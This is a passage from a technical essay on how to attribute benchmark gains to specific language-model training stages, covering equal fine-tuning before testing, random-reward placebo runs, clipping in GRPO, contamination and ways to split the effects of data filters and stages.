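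| Effect of being newer | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through task training | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Direct | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The GSM8K estimate is consistent with a direct effect of up to about six points in either direction, so newer models could still be somewhat better at mathematics for other reasons.

The calculation assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining works like task data mixed into pretraining. To check this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, it was right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

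The calculation also assumes saturation, meaning that models get enough practice for earlier practice to stop mattering. The researchers' evidence is that older models caught up. But older models would also catch up if the fine-tuning taught them real skills that newer models had learned in pretraining. For MMLU, this is unlikely because switching to the cloze format removes the newer models' lead without any training. GSM8K has no such check, and 600,000 mathematics examples could teach a good deal of mathematics as well as the form of the test.

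Results on harder benchmarks are more mixed. The researchers tested the same fine-tuned models on five benchmarks that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, adopted for its leaderboard in 2024. Newer models led on all five before the adjustment. The adjustment almost eliminated their lead on GPQA and MuSR, and cut it by 40% on BBH, where it was no longer significant. The lead fell by only 19% on MMLU Pro and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both.

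One possible reason is that the practice questions didn't match these tests well. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the lead after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This fits their explanation, but the remaining 1.6 points could also be a real improvement.

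### How this changes a stage effect

Suppose two base models have learned the answers to the same 60 of 100 test questions. Model A, pretrained without instruction-style data, gives only half of those answers in the form the test requires, while Model B, pretrained with such data, gives 90% of them in that form. Both then go through the same post-training stage, which teaches the required form and five new answers. The numbers are invented and exclude lucky guesses.

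| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known before the stage | 60 | 60 |
| Base score | 30 | 54 |
| Answers known after the stage | 65 | 65 |
| Score after the stage | 65 | 65 |
| Measured stage effect | 35 | 11 |
| Effect if both checkpoints practise the form before testing | 5 | 5 |

The measured effects of 35 and 11 points are both correct for their own runs. But most of the 35 points come from teaching model A a form that model B had already learned in pretraining, so the difference between the two effects doesn't measure the quality of the stage. If model B's developer had used a better stage that taught ten new answers, its measured effect would be 16 points, still less than half of model A's.

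Olmo 3 is closer to model B because its mid-training data includes instructions. Its post-training stages may therefore appear to add less than they would to a model pretrained only on ordinary text.

The last row uses equal fine-tuning to measure a stage effect. The developer fine-tunes the checkpoints from before and after the stage on the same task data, tests both, and subtracts the earlier checkpoint's score from the later one's. The difference estimates what the stage adds beyond familiarity with the test, which is a different quantity from the stage's total effect.

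Base scores can also fail to reflect something useful that a model learned in pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. For three of them, question-and-answer data with reasoning made up 20% of the mix. Adding a small, high-quality set to a large, diverse one had little immediate benefit, but it added another 4% after SFT. Subtracting the base score from the post-SFT score would attribute that gain to SFT, although the difference between the models came from pretraining.

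The same experiments show that equal fine-tuning doesn't always make models perform equally well. Akter and colleagues gave intensive SFT to the model pretrained without reasoning data, and report that it could not catch up. After reinforcement learning, the models that had seen reasoning data in pretraining led by 19% on the hardest benchmarks. They had seen about 200 billion tokens of it, which probably taught them much more than the form of a test. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that, among small models of the same size trained on puzzles from a two-player game, those that were stronger after pretraining stayed ahead after SFT.

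### Applying the remedy to reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other teams had trained for reasoning. The trained versions led by an average of 27 points in the original papers' scores, but the lead almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in the same way. They conclude that many reported gains from RLVR and SFT reflect familiarity with the task more than better reasoning.

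Part of the 27 points probably comes from badly measured baselines. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two of the same models, Oat-Zero and Alibaba's Instruct version, in a single set-up and found much smaller gains on MATH-500. The scores after preparation come from Wang and Heckel's own tests, which limited answers to 3,072 tokens, so preparation is not the only difference between the before and after figures.

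A more basic difficulty is that their preparation is itself reinforcement learning. The model first trains on a single problem with a known answer, then for 300 steps on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It writes 32 responses to each question and is rewarded for those that agree with the most common answer. When the stage under study is also reinforcement learning, the base model therefore gets a treatment similar to the one we want to measure. A base model that catches up may have become familiar with the test, or it may have improved in the same way as the models it caught up with.

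The result is still useful because it shows that a developer can get most of these gains with one labelled problem and a set of unlabelled ones. The gains also don't seem to come from learning individual test questions, since the models Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 did about equally well on the other half. That check can't rule out earlier contamination of the whole benchmark. Such contamination may also help explain gains from random rewards.

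DeepSeek's Qwen model, fine-tuned on reasoning traces from R1, kept its lead after the preparation. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results for a model of this kind and suggests that the preparation doesn't erase every difference.

### What equal fine-tuning may wrongly remove

The clearest risk is that task data teach the same skill that the stage taught. Suppose a stage raises a model's algebra score from 40 to 60 by improving its algebra, and long practice on solved algebra problems then brings both checkpoints to 70. The adjusted effect is zero, even though the stage taught algebra. Practice that teaches the test's form with unrelated content reduces this risk. In the ARC and HellaSwag experiment, the practice questions came from other benchmarks. Plotting the gap between the checkpoints against the number of practice examples also helps. A gap that closes after a few hundred examples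 is more likely to reflect unfamiliarity with the test's form than one that takes hundreds of thousands to close.

Fine-tuning can also damage what a post-training stage added. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained with a context of only 600 tokens, which is enough for short answers. Similar training could teach a reasoning model to stop writing the long derivations it needs.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) makes a broader case for the method by ranking 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's own training data. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead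 of 76%.

Better agreement doesn't prove that the adjusted rankings are right. If fine-tuning removed every difference except the effect of pretraining compute, the rankings would agree very well but hide any real advantage from better data. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the rankings reflect something the models already had, since base models that predicted new text better before fine-tuning usually ranked higher on benchmarks afterwards (τ = 0.78).

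Their choice of benchmarks may make the method look a little better than it is. They dropped five benchmarks because, on each, more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, had not improved after fine-tuning. Selecting benchmarks by their results after fine-tuning favours those where the method works.

Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning a model before testing it measures its potential and should not replace direct testing, which shows whether the model is ready to use. A safety evaluator may need both, because the score after fine-tuning is closer to what someone could get from open weights with further training.

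### Costs, and tests without training data

Fine-tuning the 56 models and their variants took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, while all the testing took about 400. Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, each the best of at least three runs. A developer who wants to adjust one stage effect needs to fine-tune only two checkpoints per test, which takes much less compute.

The choice of task data can matter as much as the cost. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They did not test how much the choice of dataset would change the gap between two models, which matters more here. A developer should still choose the data before seeing the results, or report the adjusted effect for several datasets.

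Many tests have no training data. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt is easy but may not be enough, because the leads of 7 and 19 points appeared even with five examples in every prompt. For multiple-choice tests of knowledge, cloze scoring is a better option and needs no training.

Wang and Heckel designed their method for the remaining cases. In a timing test with a small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as direct testing, compared with 32 times for SFT. On a set of clinical cases with no training data, it raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%. The single labelled example matters on such tests. Without it, another small model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time always wins a majority vote. The method doesn't suit code, where two correct programs can look quite different.

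The designers of a new benchmark can avoid much of this trouble by publishing training tasks with it, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. The paper warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, a gain may only show that the model reused a template. It adds that if the two sets have nothing in common, the lack of a gain doesn't show that the model can't learn. It therefore specifies which parts of each test task the training tasks prepare for and what changes at test time.

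## What do control runs show?

The total effect of a run combines the effects of the training signal and the choice of data with the effect the procedure would have had regardless of either. A developer can separate these effects by training extra copies of the same checkpoint and changing one thing at a time. The table gives invented scores for a base model and three RLVR runs that used the same number of problems, sampled answers and update steps.

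| Arm | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 40 | |
| Placebo run: random rewards, random problems | 48 | 8 |
| Real rewards, random problems | 55 | 7 |
| Real rewards, selected problems | 61 | 6 |

The score rises 21 points, from 40 to 61. The placebo run, which repeats the whole procedure but assigns rewards at random, accounts for 8 of those points, so these can't come from learning which answers are right. Real rewards add another 7 points, and selecting the problems adds the remaining 6. A paper that reported only the first and last scores might attribute all 21 points to its selection method.

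A placebo run can also lower the score. If it had scored 35, the real rewards would have contributed 20 points, some of which would have made up for that drop.

The split depends on the order of the arms. Suppose the developer also trains with random rewards on the selected problems, and that run scores 50.

| | Random problems | Selected problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 48 | 50 |
| Real rewards | 55 | 61 |

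If we add the real rewards first, they add 7 points and selection adds 6. If we select the problems first, selection adds 2 points and the real rewards add 11. Selection adds 4 points more when the rewards are real, as we might expect if the developer chose problems that the model sometimes solves. Those 4 points are an interaction, and we count them toward whichever change we make last. The developer can report the interaction separately or average the two orders, which gives 9 points for the rewards and 4 for selection.

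### What makes a good placebo

A placebo signal should carry no information about which answers are better, and a merely noisy signal doesn't meet that standard. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey errors in automatic checkers and measure how informative a reward is with

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which left J at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

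The placebo should also update the model about as often as the real signal does. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each problem. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. When all the answers get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the problem causes no update. With 16 answers per problem and a pass rate of 95%, this happens for 44% of problems under real rewards but almost never under coin tosses, so the placebo run would make many more updates. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers to each problem avoids this, because it keeps the number of rewarded answers the same while removing the connection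 between reward and correctness.

As a control for preference training, a developer can choose the preferred response in each pair at random. SFT has no equally clean control, because the responses themselves are the training signal. The closest substitute is to train on the model's own unfiltered answers, similar to the run on wrong answers in the compute-responsive study.

### How much do random rewards add?

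In the best-known placebo runs, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems each time and changed only the reward.

| Reward | An answer earns it if it... | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | is right | 29.1 |
| Majority | matches the commonest of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | matches a commonest answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
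| Random | wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

The random reward is the only true placebo among the four substitutes for correct rewards. A format reward teaches the model where to put its answer. An incorrect label may still be close to the right value, so it can reinforce reasoning that is mostly sound.

The random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct ones, and correct rewards added another 7.7 points. The base score, which was probably about 15 points too low in these experiments, affects the 74% but not the 7.7 points, which are a difference between two trained models. An earlier announcement, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. The gain from random rewards differs by 5.6 points between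 the two accounts, while the gap between correct and random rewards changes only from 8.8 to 7.7.

On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo 2, stayed roughly level or got worse with random rewards, so nearly all of any gain they made with correct rewards came from the reward signal.

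### Why would a random reward help?

Coin-toss rewards are as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, prevents this. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its value at the time of sampling, clipping removes updates that would raise it further but keeps those that would lower it. Once the probability has fallen more than 20% below that value, clipping removes updates that would lower it further.

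Clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. A token with a probability of 5% reaches its upper limit at 6%, and beyond that only updates that lower its probability take effect. A token at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. It can still fall below its lower limit of 68%, where only updates that raise its probability take effect.

One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in the middle of a solution, although the model can't run it. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, less than half the reported gain. Even this may be an overestimate, because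 the model may tend to use code on easier problems.

Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a similar jump from an irrelevant prompt, which improved the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

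The direct evidence on clipping is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned it off in three ways, the model did not show the same rise in 650 steps, although runs with other seeds sometimes improved or got worse by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same Qwen model under random rewards. Performance stayed level with RLoo and REBEL, which don't use clipping, while GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. On a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the choice that was already more probable.

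*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite. The researchers followed Shao and colleagues' settings but used different training software. Their runs often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

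That calculation compares the sizes of the pushes but not their directions. Random pushes largely cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the sum of pushes in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of steps. A steady push 17 times smaller than the random ones would match their sum after about 17² = 289 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The true ratio could be much larger than 17, so clipping may not be responsible, but the calculation doesn't rule it out.

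### Leaked answers or a suitable task?

Random rewards might also make it easier for the model to recall test answers it saw in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a set released in May 2025. Like Tu and colleagues' test, this suggests that test problems leaked into the pretraining data, but it does not show whether the leak explains the gain from random rewards.

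Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten calculation steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it scored higher than the best of 16 answers from the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the earlier gains, but their experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Long arithmetic with answers such as 6490.42220471333 differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty, and a model can be strong at one and weak at the other. The rewards also differed in form. The correct reward was a graded score from 0 to 1, because exact answers were too rare to train on, while the random reward was all or nothing.

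*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for recalled answers inside the model and reports that particular layers switch it from reasoning to memorisation. The paper picks the questions for these tests by outcome, treating as leaked any that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Some questions would move from wrong to right by chance even if nothing had leaked, so the group probably includes questions the model had never seen.

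The remaining explanation is that random rewards help when the model is already good at the task. Chen and colleagues develop it with a simple calculation. If *c* of *G* sampled answers are correct, perfect rewards would give the correct answers a total push of

c(G − c) / G

before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They call the part of this push that random rewards remove "damage", and show that the average damage is also c(G − c)/G. With 16 answers, it is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so stronger models suffer less damage.

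However, random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, no matter how strong the model is. The calculation may explain why strong models train more smoothly under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why their scores rise.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the effect is not unique to Qwen, although Shao and colleagues had found that the plain Llama models got worse. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, then collapsed when the updates grew too large. A run with clipping also improved the model's score. These results don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama base model and the teacher that wrote the traces show signs of having seen MATH-500. Some of the gain may also come from finishing more answers within the 8,192-token limit.

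Newly generated problems give better evidence on whether leaked answers explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on synthetic arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Eight random-reward runs started from a checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and four of them raised accuracy from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Recalling leaked answers can't explain those gains. The mid-training mix contained task-focused data, so the checkpoint may already have had the ability to solve such problems without reliably using it.

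Random updates may tend to strengthen habits the model already has, which would explain these results. The score would then rise when the habit suits the test, whether that habit is recalling an answer, writing code or setting out a solution properly. This explanation is tentative because nobody has shown what determines whether a particular run raises the score.

A developer can use a placebo run without settling the dispute, because the run measures whatever the procedure does without an informative signal. The model, algorithm, problems and test must match those in the main run. *Spurious Rewards* now recommends such runs as diagnostic controls.

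### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues use the placebo gain as a measurement in its own right. They define a checkpoint's "reachability" as the highest average score it can achieve through training, within stated limits on the method, the information supplied and the budget. Random-reward training is one permitted method, so its average score is a lower bound on reachability. Because the rewards carry no information about correctness, any improvement must come from what the model already has and the information in the prompts.

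Mao and colleagues interpret their results from OLMo 2 checkpoints as three stages of development. Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, correct and random rewards each added about half a point. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points. The evidence for the third stage is weak, because random rewards added more than 10 points on average at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints and lowered the score by 11.8 points at another.

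In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no real problems to learn from in either case, so the gain must come from practising its response to the instruction.

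Mao and colleagues also tested whether the starting model matters when everything else is equal. They had two checkpoints each write a set of answers and assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, 16 times per combination of checkpoint and set.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
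| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The second row is weak evidence. Its average gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs totals 72 points, and the best run gained 66.5 of them. The other 15 runs averaged about 0.4 points. The last row is more convincing because no run in it gained more than 43.5 points, so at least six must have improved to produce the average. The mid-training checkpoint seems to respond more to the same random signal.

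Reporting only the best control run also reintroduces information about correctness, since picking that run requires knowing the right answers. The average over all seeds avoids this, and developers should subtract that average from the result of the real-reward arm. They also can't reuse an average measured on another model, or even on an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

### Splitting the effect of a filter

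In the invented scores at the start, selecting the problems added 6 points. That gain may come partly from choosing better problems within each topic and partly from changing the mix of topics. *Counterfactual Gate—Support Decomposition* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the two effects using four training sets with the same number of tokens.

| | Original mix of topics | Mix that the filter produces |
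|---|---|---|
| Any examples | D00 | D01 |
| Only examples that pass the filter | D10 | D11 |

D11 resembles the data a developer would normally get from the filter. D00 has no filtering but keeps each topic's share of the original pool. If Y is the score after training on a set, the three parts are

- E = Y(D10) − Y(D00), the effect of keeping only examples that pass while the topics stay the same
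- S = Y(D01) − Y(D00), the effect of the new mix of topics without filtering
- I = Y(D11) − Y(D10) − Y(D01) + Y(D00), the interaction between them

Adding them cancels every term except two, so the filter's total effect is

Δ = Y(D11) − Y(D00) = E + S + I

For example, if the four sets D00, D10, D01 and D11 give scores of 50, 54, 53 and 58, then E is 4, S is 3, I is 1 and Δ is 8. Unlike a chain of arms, this design measures the interaction separately. E isn't a pure measure of quality, because examples that pass the filter may also be shorter or better formatted.

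The developer must define topics from the input text before filtering. If the topics are based on the filter's decisions or reasons for rejection, the topic groups, which are meant to stay constant, will include part of the treatment.

Han and colleagues tested the design on a small retrieval model that matches Korean product queries to categories. It isn't a language model, so the results don't measure how large these effects are in post-training. One filter kept examples that passed a category check and a translation check. Another kept examples for which the generating model reported at least 75% confidence. The figures below are counts of correct answers on held-out queries, with 95% confidence intervals for E and S in brackets.

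| Data and filter | E | S | I | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean–English, two checks | 29.7 (26.8 to 32.9) | 0.0 (−2.3 to 2.2) | −0.5 | 29.2 |
| Korean–Japanese, two checks | 5.6 (3.9 to 7.3) | −0.2 (−0.8 to 0.5) | −0.2 | 5.2 |
| Korean–English, confidence | 27.3 (24.4 to 30.3) | 0.1 (−4.1 to 3.4) | −2.7 | 24.8 |

To decide which effects were real, a placebo test replaced the filter's verdicts with random ones that passed the same share of examples. The test was repeated 200 times, and the threshold for a real effect was the size that 95% of the resulting false effects stayed below. For E, that threshold was 14 items in Korean–English and 5 in Korean–Japanese. The Korean–English results are well above their threshold. The Korean–Japanese result of 5.6 is barely above its threshold, which could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 6.

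No estimate of S or I passed its threshold, and Han and colleagues call these effects unresolved rather than zero. The intervals do limit the size of S, which in Korean–English is at most a small fraction of E.

The results also depend on how finely the developer divides the topics. In a smaller set of runs, E was about 16 items with four or eight topics and 9.8 with sixteen. Each number of topics defines a slightly different estimand, so none of these values is the single correct answer.

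### When a training set can't exist

D10 is often the hardest set to build, because it needs enough examples that pass the filter in every topic. In the earlier example, the filter kept 200 of 1,000 algebra problems and 800 of 1,000 geometry problems. A D10 set of 1,000 problems would need 500 algebra problems that pass, but only 200 do, so the largest possible set has 400 problems, 200 from each topic. In general, D10's share of the pool can't exceed the lowest pass rate of any topic, which here is 20%.

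This problem is a lack of overlap, which requires every kind of example to have some chance of being selected and some chance of being left out. A smaller training set solves it if a few examples in a topic pass the filter, but no size works if none do. In a pool of generated mathematics problems, Han and colleagues found that the filter had removed two of the four problem types completely, so D10 could not be built. They suggest first measuring the effect of dropping those types from the unfiltered data, then splitting the rest of the filter's effect as before. Reporting only the second step would leave out the effect of removing whole problem types, the filter's most drastic change.

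Small pools are also hard to match to a token target because developers can't split an example. Han and colleagues require each set to come within 0.5% of its target without exceeding any topic's quota. For the mathematics pool, no combination of examples met that rule at 1,989 tokens, but one did at 1,939. For four of five pools of database queries, none of the sizes they tried worked. They didn't train on any of these pools because results from so few examples would have been too noisy to interpret.

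### Randomising what goes into training

Four arms can test one filter. To compare many sources or topics, a developer can include each one in a training run by an independent coin toss, train many models on different random combinations, and fit a regression

Y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ... + bₖxₖ + error

where xⱼ is 1 if topic j was in that run and 0 otherwise. The coefficient bⱼ estimates the topic's average marginal effect, the average change in score from adding the topic to a random combination of the others. The coin tosses ensure that the topic's inclusion doesn't depend on its difficulty or on which other topics are present.

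Using coin tosses to decide which topics each run includes is efficient because every run provides evidence about every topic. Suppose there are ten topics and the developer can do 44 runs. A leave-one-out design, with four models trained on all the data and four trained without each topic, gives a standard error of 0.71σ per topic, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With coin tosses, about 22 runs include any given topic and 22 leave it out, so the standard error is about 0.30σ. The leave-one-out design would need more than five times as many runs to match that. In practice the advantage of coin tosses is a little smaller, because the regression also has to estimate the other coefficients.

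The measured effect of a dataset depends on how often the other datasets are included. Suppose two datasets teach the same thing, and either one alone raises the score by 10 points, but having both adds nothing more. Adding the first helps only when the second is absent, so its average marginal effect is 5 points if each has a 50% chance of inclusion and 1 point if each has a 90% chance. Removing one dataset from the full mix would not change the score, although removing both would lower it by 10 points.

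Training length also affects what the coefficient measures. If every run has the same number of steps, adding a topic leaves less training time for the others, so the coefficient measures the topic's effect relative to the rest of the mix. If larger sets get more steps, the coefficient also includes the effect of extra training.

### Seeds and cost

An extra arm adds noise of its own. If the run that scored 55 in the first table had scored 53 by chance, the real rewards would seem to add 5 points instead of 7, and selection 8 instead of 6. The total would still be 21, so it would not reveal the error.

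If each arm has n runs and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two arms has a standard error of σ√(2/n). An interaction combines four arms, so its standard error is 2σ/√n, and estimating it with the same precision takes about twice as many runs per arm. If σ is 2 points, about 8 runs per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and about 15 give the same chance of detecting a 3-point interaction.

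Placebo arms may need more runs. In Mao and colleagues' early mid-training runs, half the seeds gained roughly 54 points and the rest gained about nothing on average. With that much variation, an average over eight seeds has a standard error of about 10 points. The developer should give more runs to arms that vary more, in proportion to their standard deviations.

Comparisons of data need fresh random samples as well as fresh training seeds. Training 30 models on a single random sample would give a precise score for that sample, but the sample might be unusually good or bad. Han and colleagues drew ten samples for each of their main comparisons and trained three models on each sample.

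One run of Apertus's charter training took 64 node-hours, so running the three trained arms from the first table eight times each would take about 1,500. The same design would take up to 6,900 node-hours for preference training. A single placebo run takes much less compute and can reveal a serious problem if it gains about as much as the real one. If it shows no gain, one seed is only weak evidence that there is no such problem.

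Control runs on smaller models take less compute but are an unreliable substitute for runs on larger ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took over 100 steps to improve, while the 7B model improved within 50. Chen and colleagues couldn't get similar gains from the smaller model.

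## How far does one stage's effect depend on the others?

A training stage starts from the checkpoint left by earlier stages, so its effect depends on what they did. A developer can measure this dependence by training a model with each combination of stages. The scores below are invented.

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 20 | 26 |
| Mid-training | 32 | 50 |

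Reinforcement learning (RL) adds 6 points without mid-training and 18 points with it, so the interaction between the stages is 12 points. Mid-training adds 12 points without RL and 24 with it, which is the same 12-point difference. Both RL figures are correct, but a developer who trains only the full pipeline will see only the 18-point gain.

### Dividing the credit

The two stages together add 30 points, and there are several ways to divide them.

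| Method | Mid-training | RL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count mid-training first | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Count RL first | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Remove one stage at a time from the full pipeline | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Shapley average | 18 | 12 | 30 |

"First" here refers to the order of counting, not the order of training. In all four rows, the model that gets both stages goes through mid-training and then RL. Training a model in the opposite order would be a fifth run with its own score.

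As with rewards and data selection earlier, whichever stage we count last is credited with the whole interaction. Removing one stage at a time counts the interaction twice, which is why the credits sum to 42. If the model learns much the same thing from each stage, as with the two overlapping datasets in the previous section, removing either one has little effect, and the credits sum to less than the pipeline added.

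The Shapley average comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players. Each stage gets the average of what it adds over all counting orders. Here mid-training gets (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 points and RL gets (18 + 6) / 2 = 12. With n stages there are n! orders, and the calculation needs a score for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of stages. For the four post-training stages of Apertus, that would mean scoring 16 pipelines, including some that nobody would want to use, such as charter training on a model that can't yet follow instructions.

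The Shapley credits always sum to the total and treat the stages symmetrically, but RL's credit of 12 points isn't the effect of any single change to this pipeline. Developers usually need to know the effect of a specific change. Someone who already has the mid-trained model and is deciding whether to pay for RL needs the 18 points it would add, and someone deciding whether to drop mid-training from the full pipeline needs the 24 points that would be lost.

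The credits also depend on how we divide training into stages. Suppose we split mid-training into two halves that are useless without each other. The four scores in the first table stay the same, but RL's Shapley credit falls from 12 to 10 points because the interaction is now divided among three stages instead of two.

The apparent interaction between stages also depends on the scale used to measure it. If RL raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 75% and another's from 80% to 90%, it adds 25 points to the first and 10 to the second, which looks like a strong interaction. But RL halves the error rate of both models, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a proportional reduction in error.

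Finally, a comparison "without mid-training" has to specify what happens to the compute mid-training would have used. The developer could save it, spend it on more ordinary pretraining or spend it on longer RL, and each choice gives a different comparison. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training data in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. Removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, and we can't infer the effect of one from an estimate for another.

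### Mid-training and RL in existing models

*PRISM* (2026) reports that, in experiments on six model families, mid-training followed by RL raised the average score over six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Mid-training added 14 to 18 points and RL another 8 to 12. RL applied directly to the base models was much less effective, and most of those models stayed near zero on AIME.

The paper concludes that mid-training contributes most of the gain. This ranking is based on mid-training's gain before RL is added, so all the extra gain from combining the two stages is credited to RL. Since RL achieved less without mid-training, removing mid-training from the full pipeline would lower the score by more than the 14 to 18 points credited to it.

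The size of the interaction also depends on the test. *MidTool* (2026) studies models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that learn to use software tools. The mid-trained models improved faster at the start of RL, but the base models later came close to them in training reward. On outside benchmarks, the mid-trained models remained clearly ahead after RL. A developer who looked only at training reward might conclude that RL makes mid-training unnecessary.

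A lead that survives RL isn't evidence of an interaction either. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model scored 63.2 before RL on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and a model without mid-training scored 61.2. After 20 steps of RL, they scored 63.0 and 60.4. RL had barely changed either model, and there was only one run of each, so the paper claims only that the early steps of RL did not erase the lead.

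### Controlling the whole pipeline

It is hard to find out why the stages interact in public models because we rarely know exactly what their pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems. Each problem starts as a graph showing which quantities depend on which others. A template turns the graph into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if the final number and every required step are right, so lucky guesses rarely pass.

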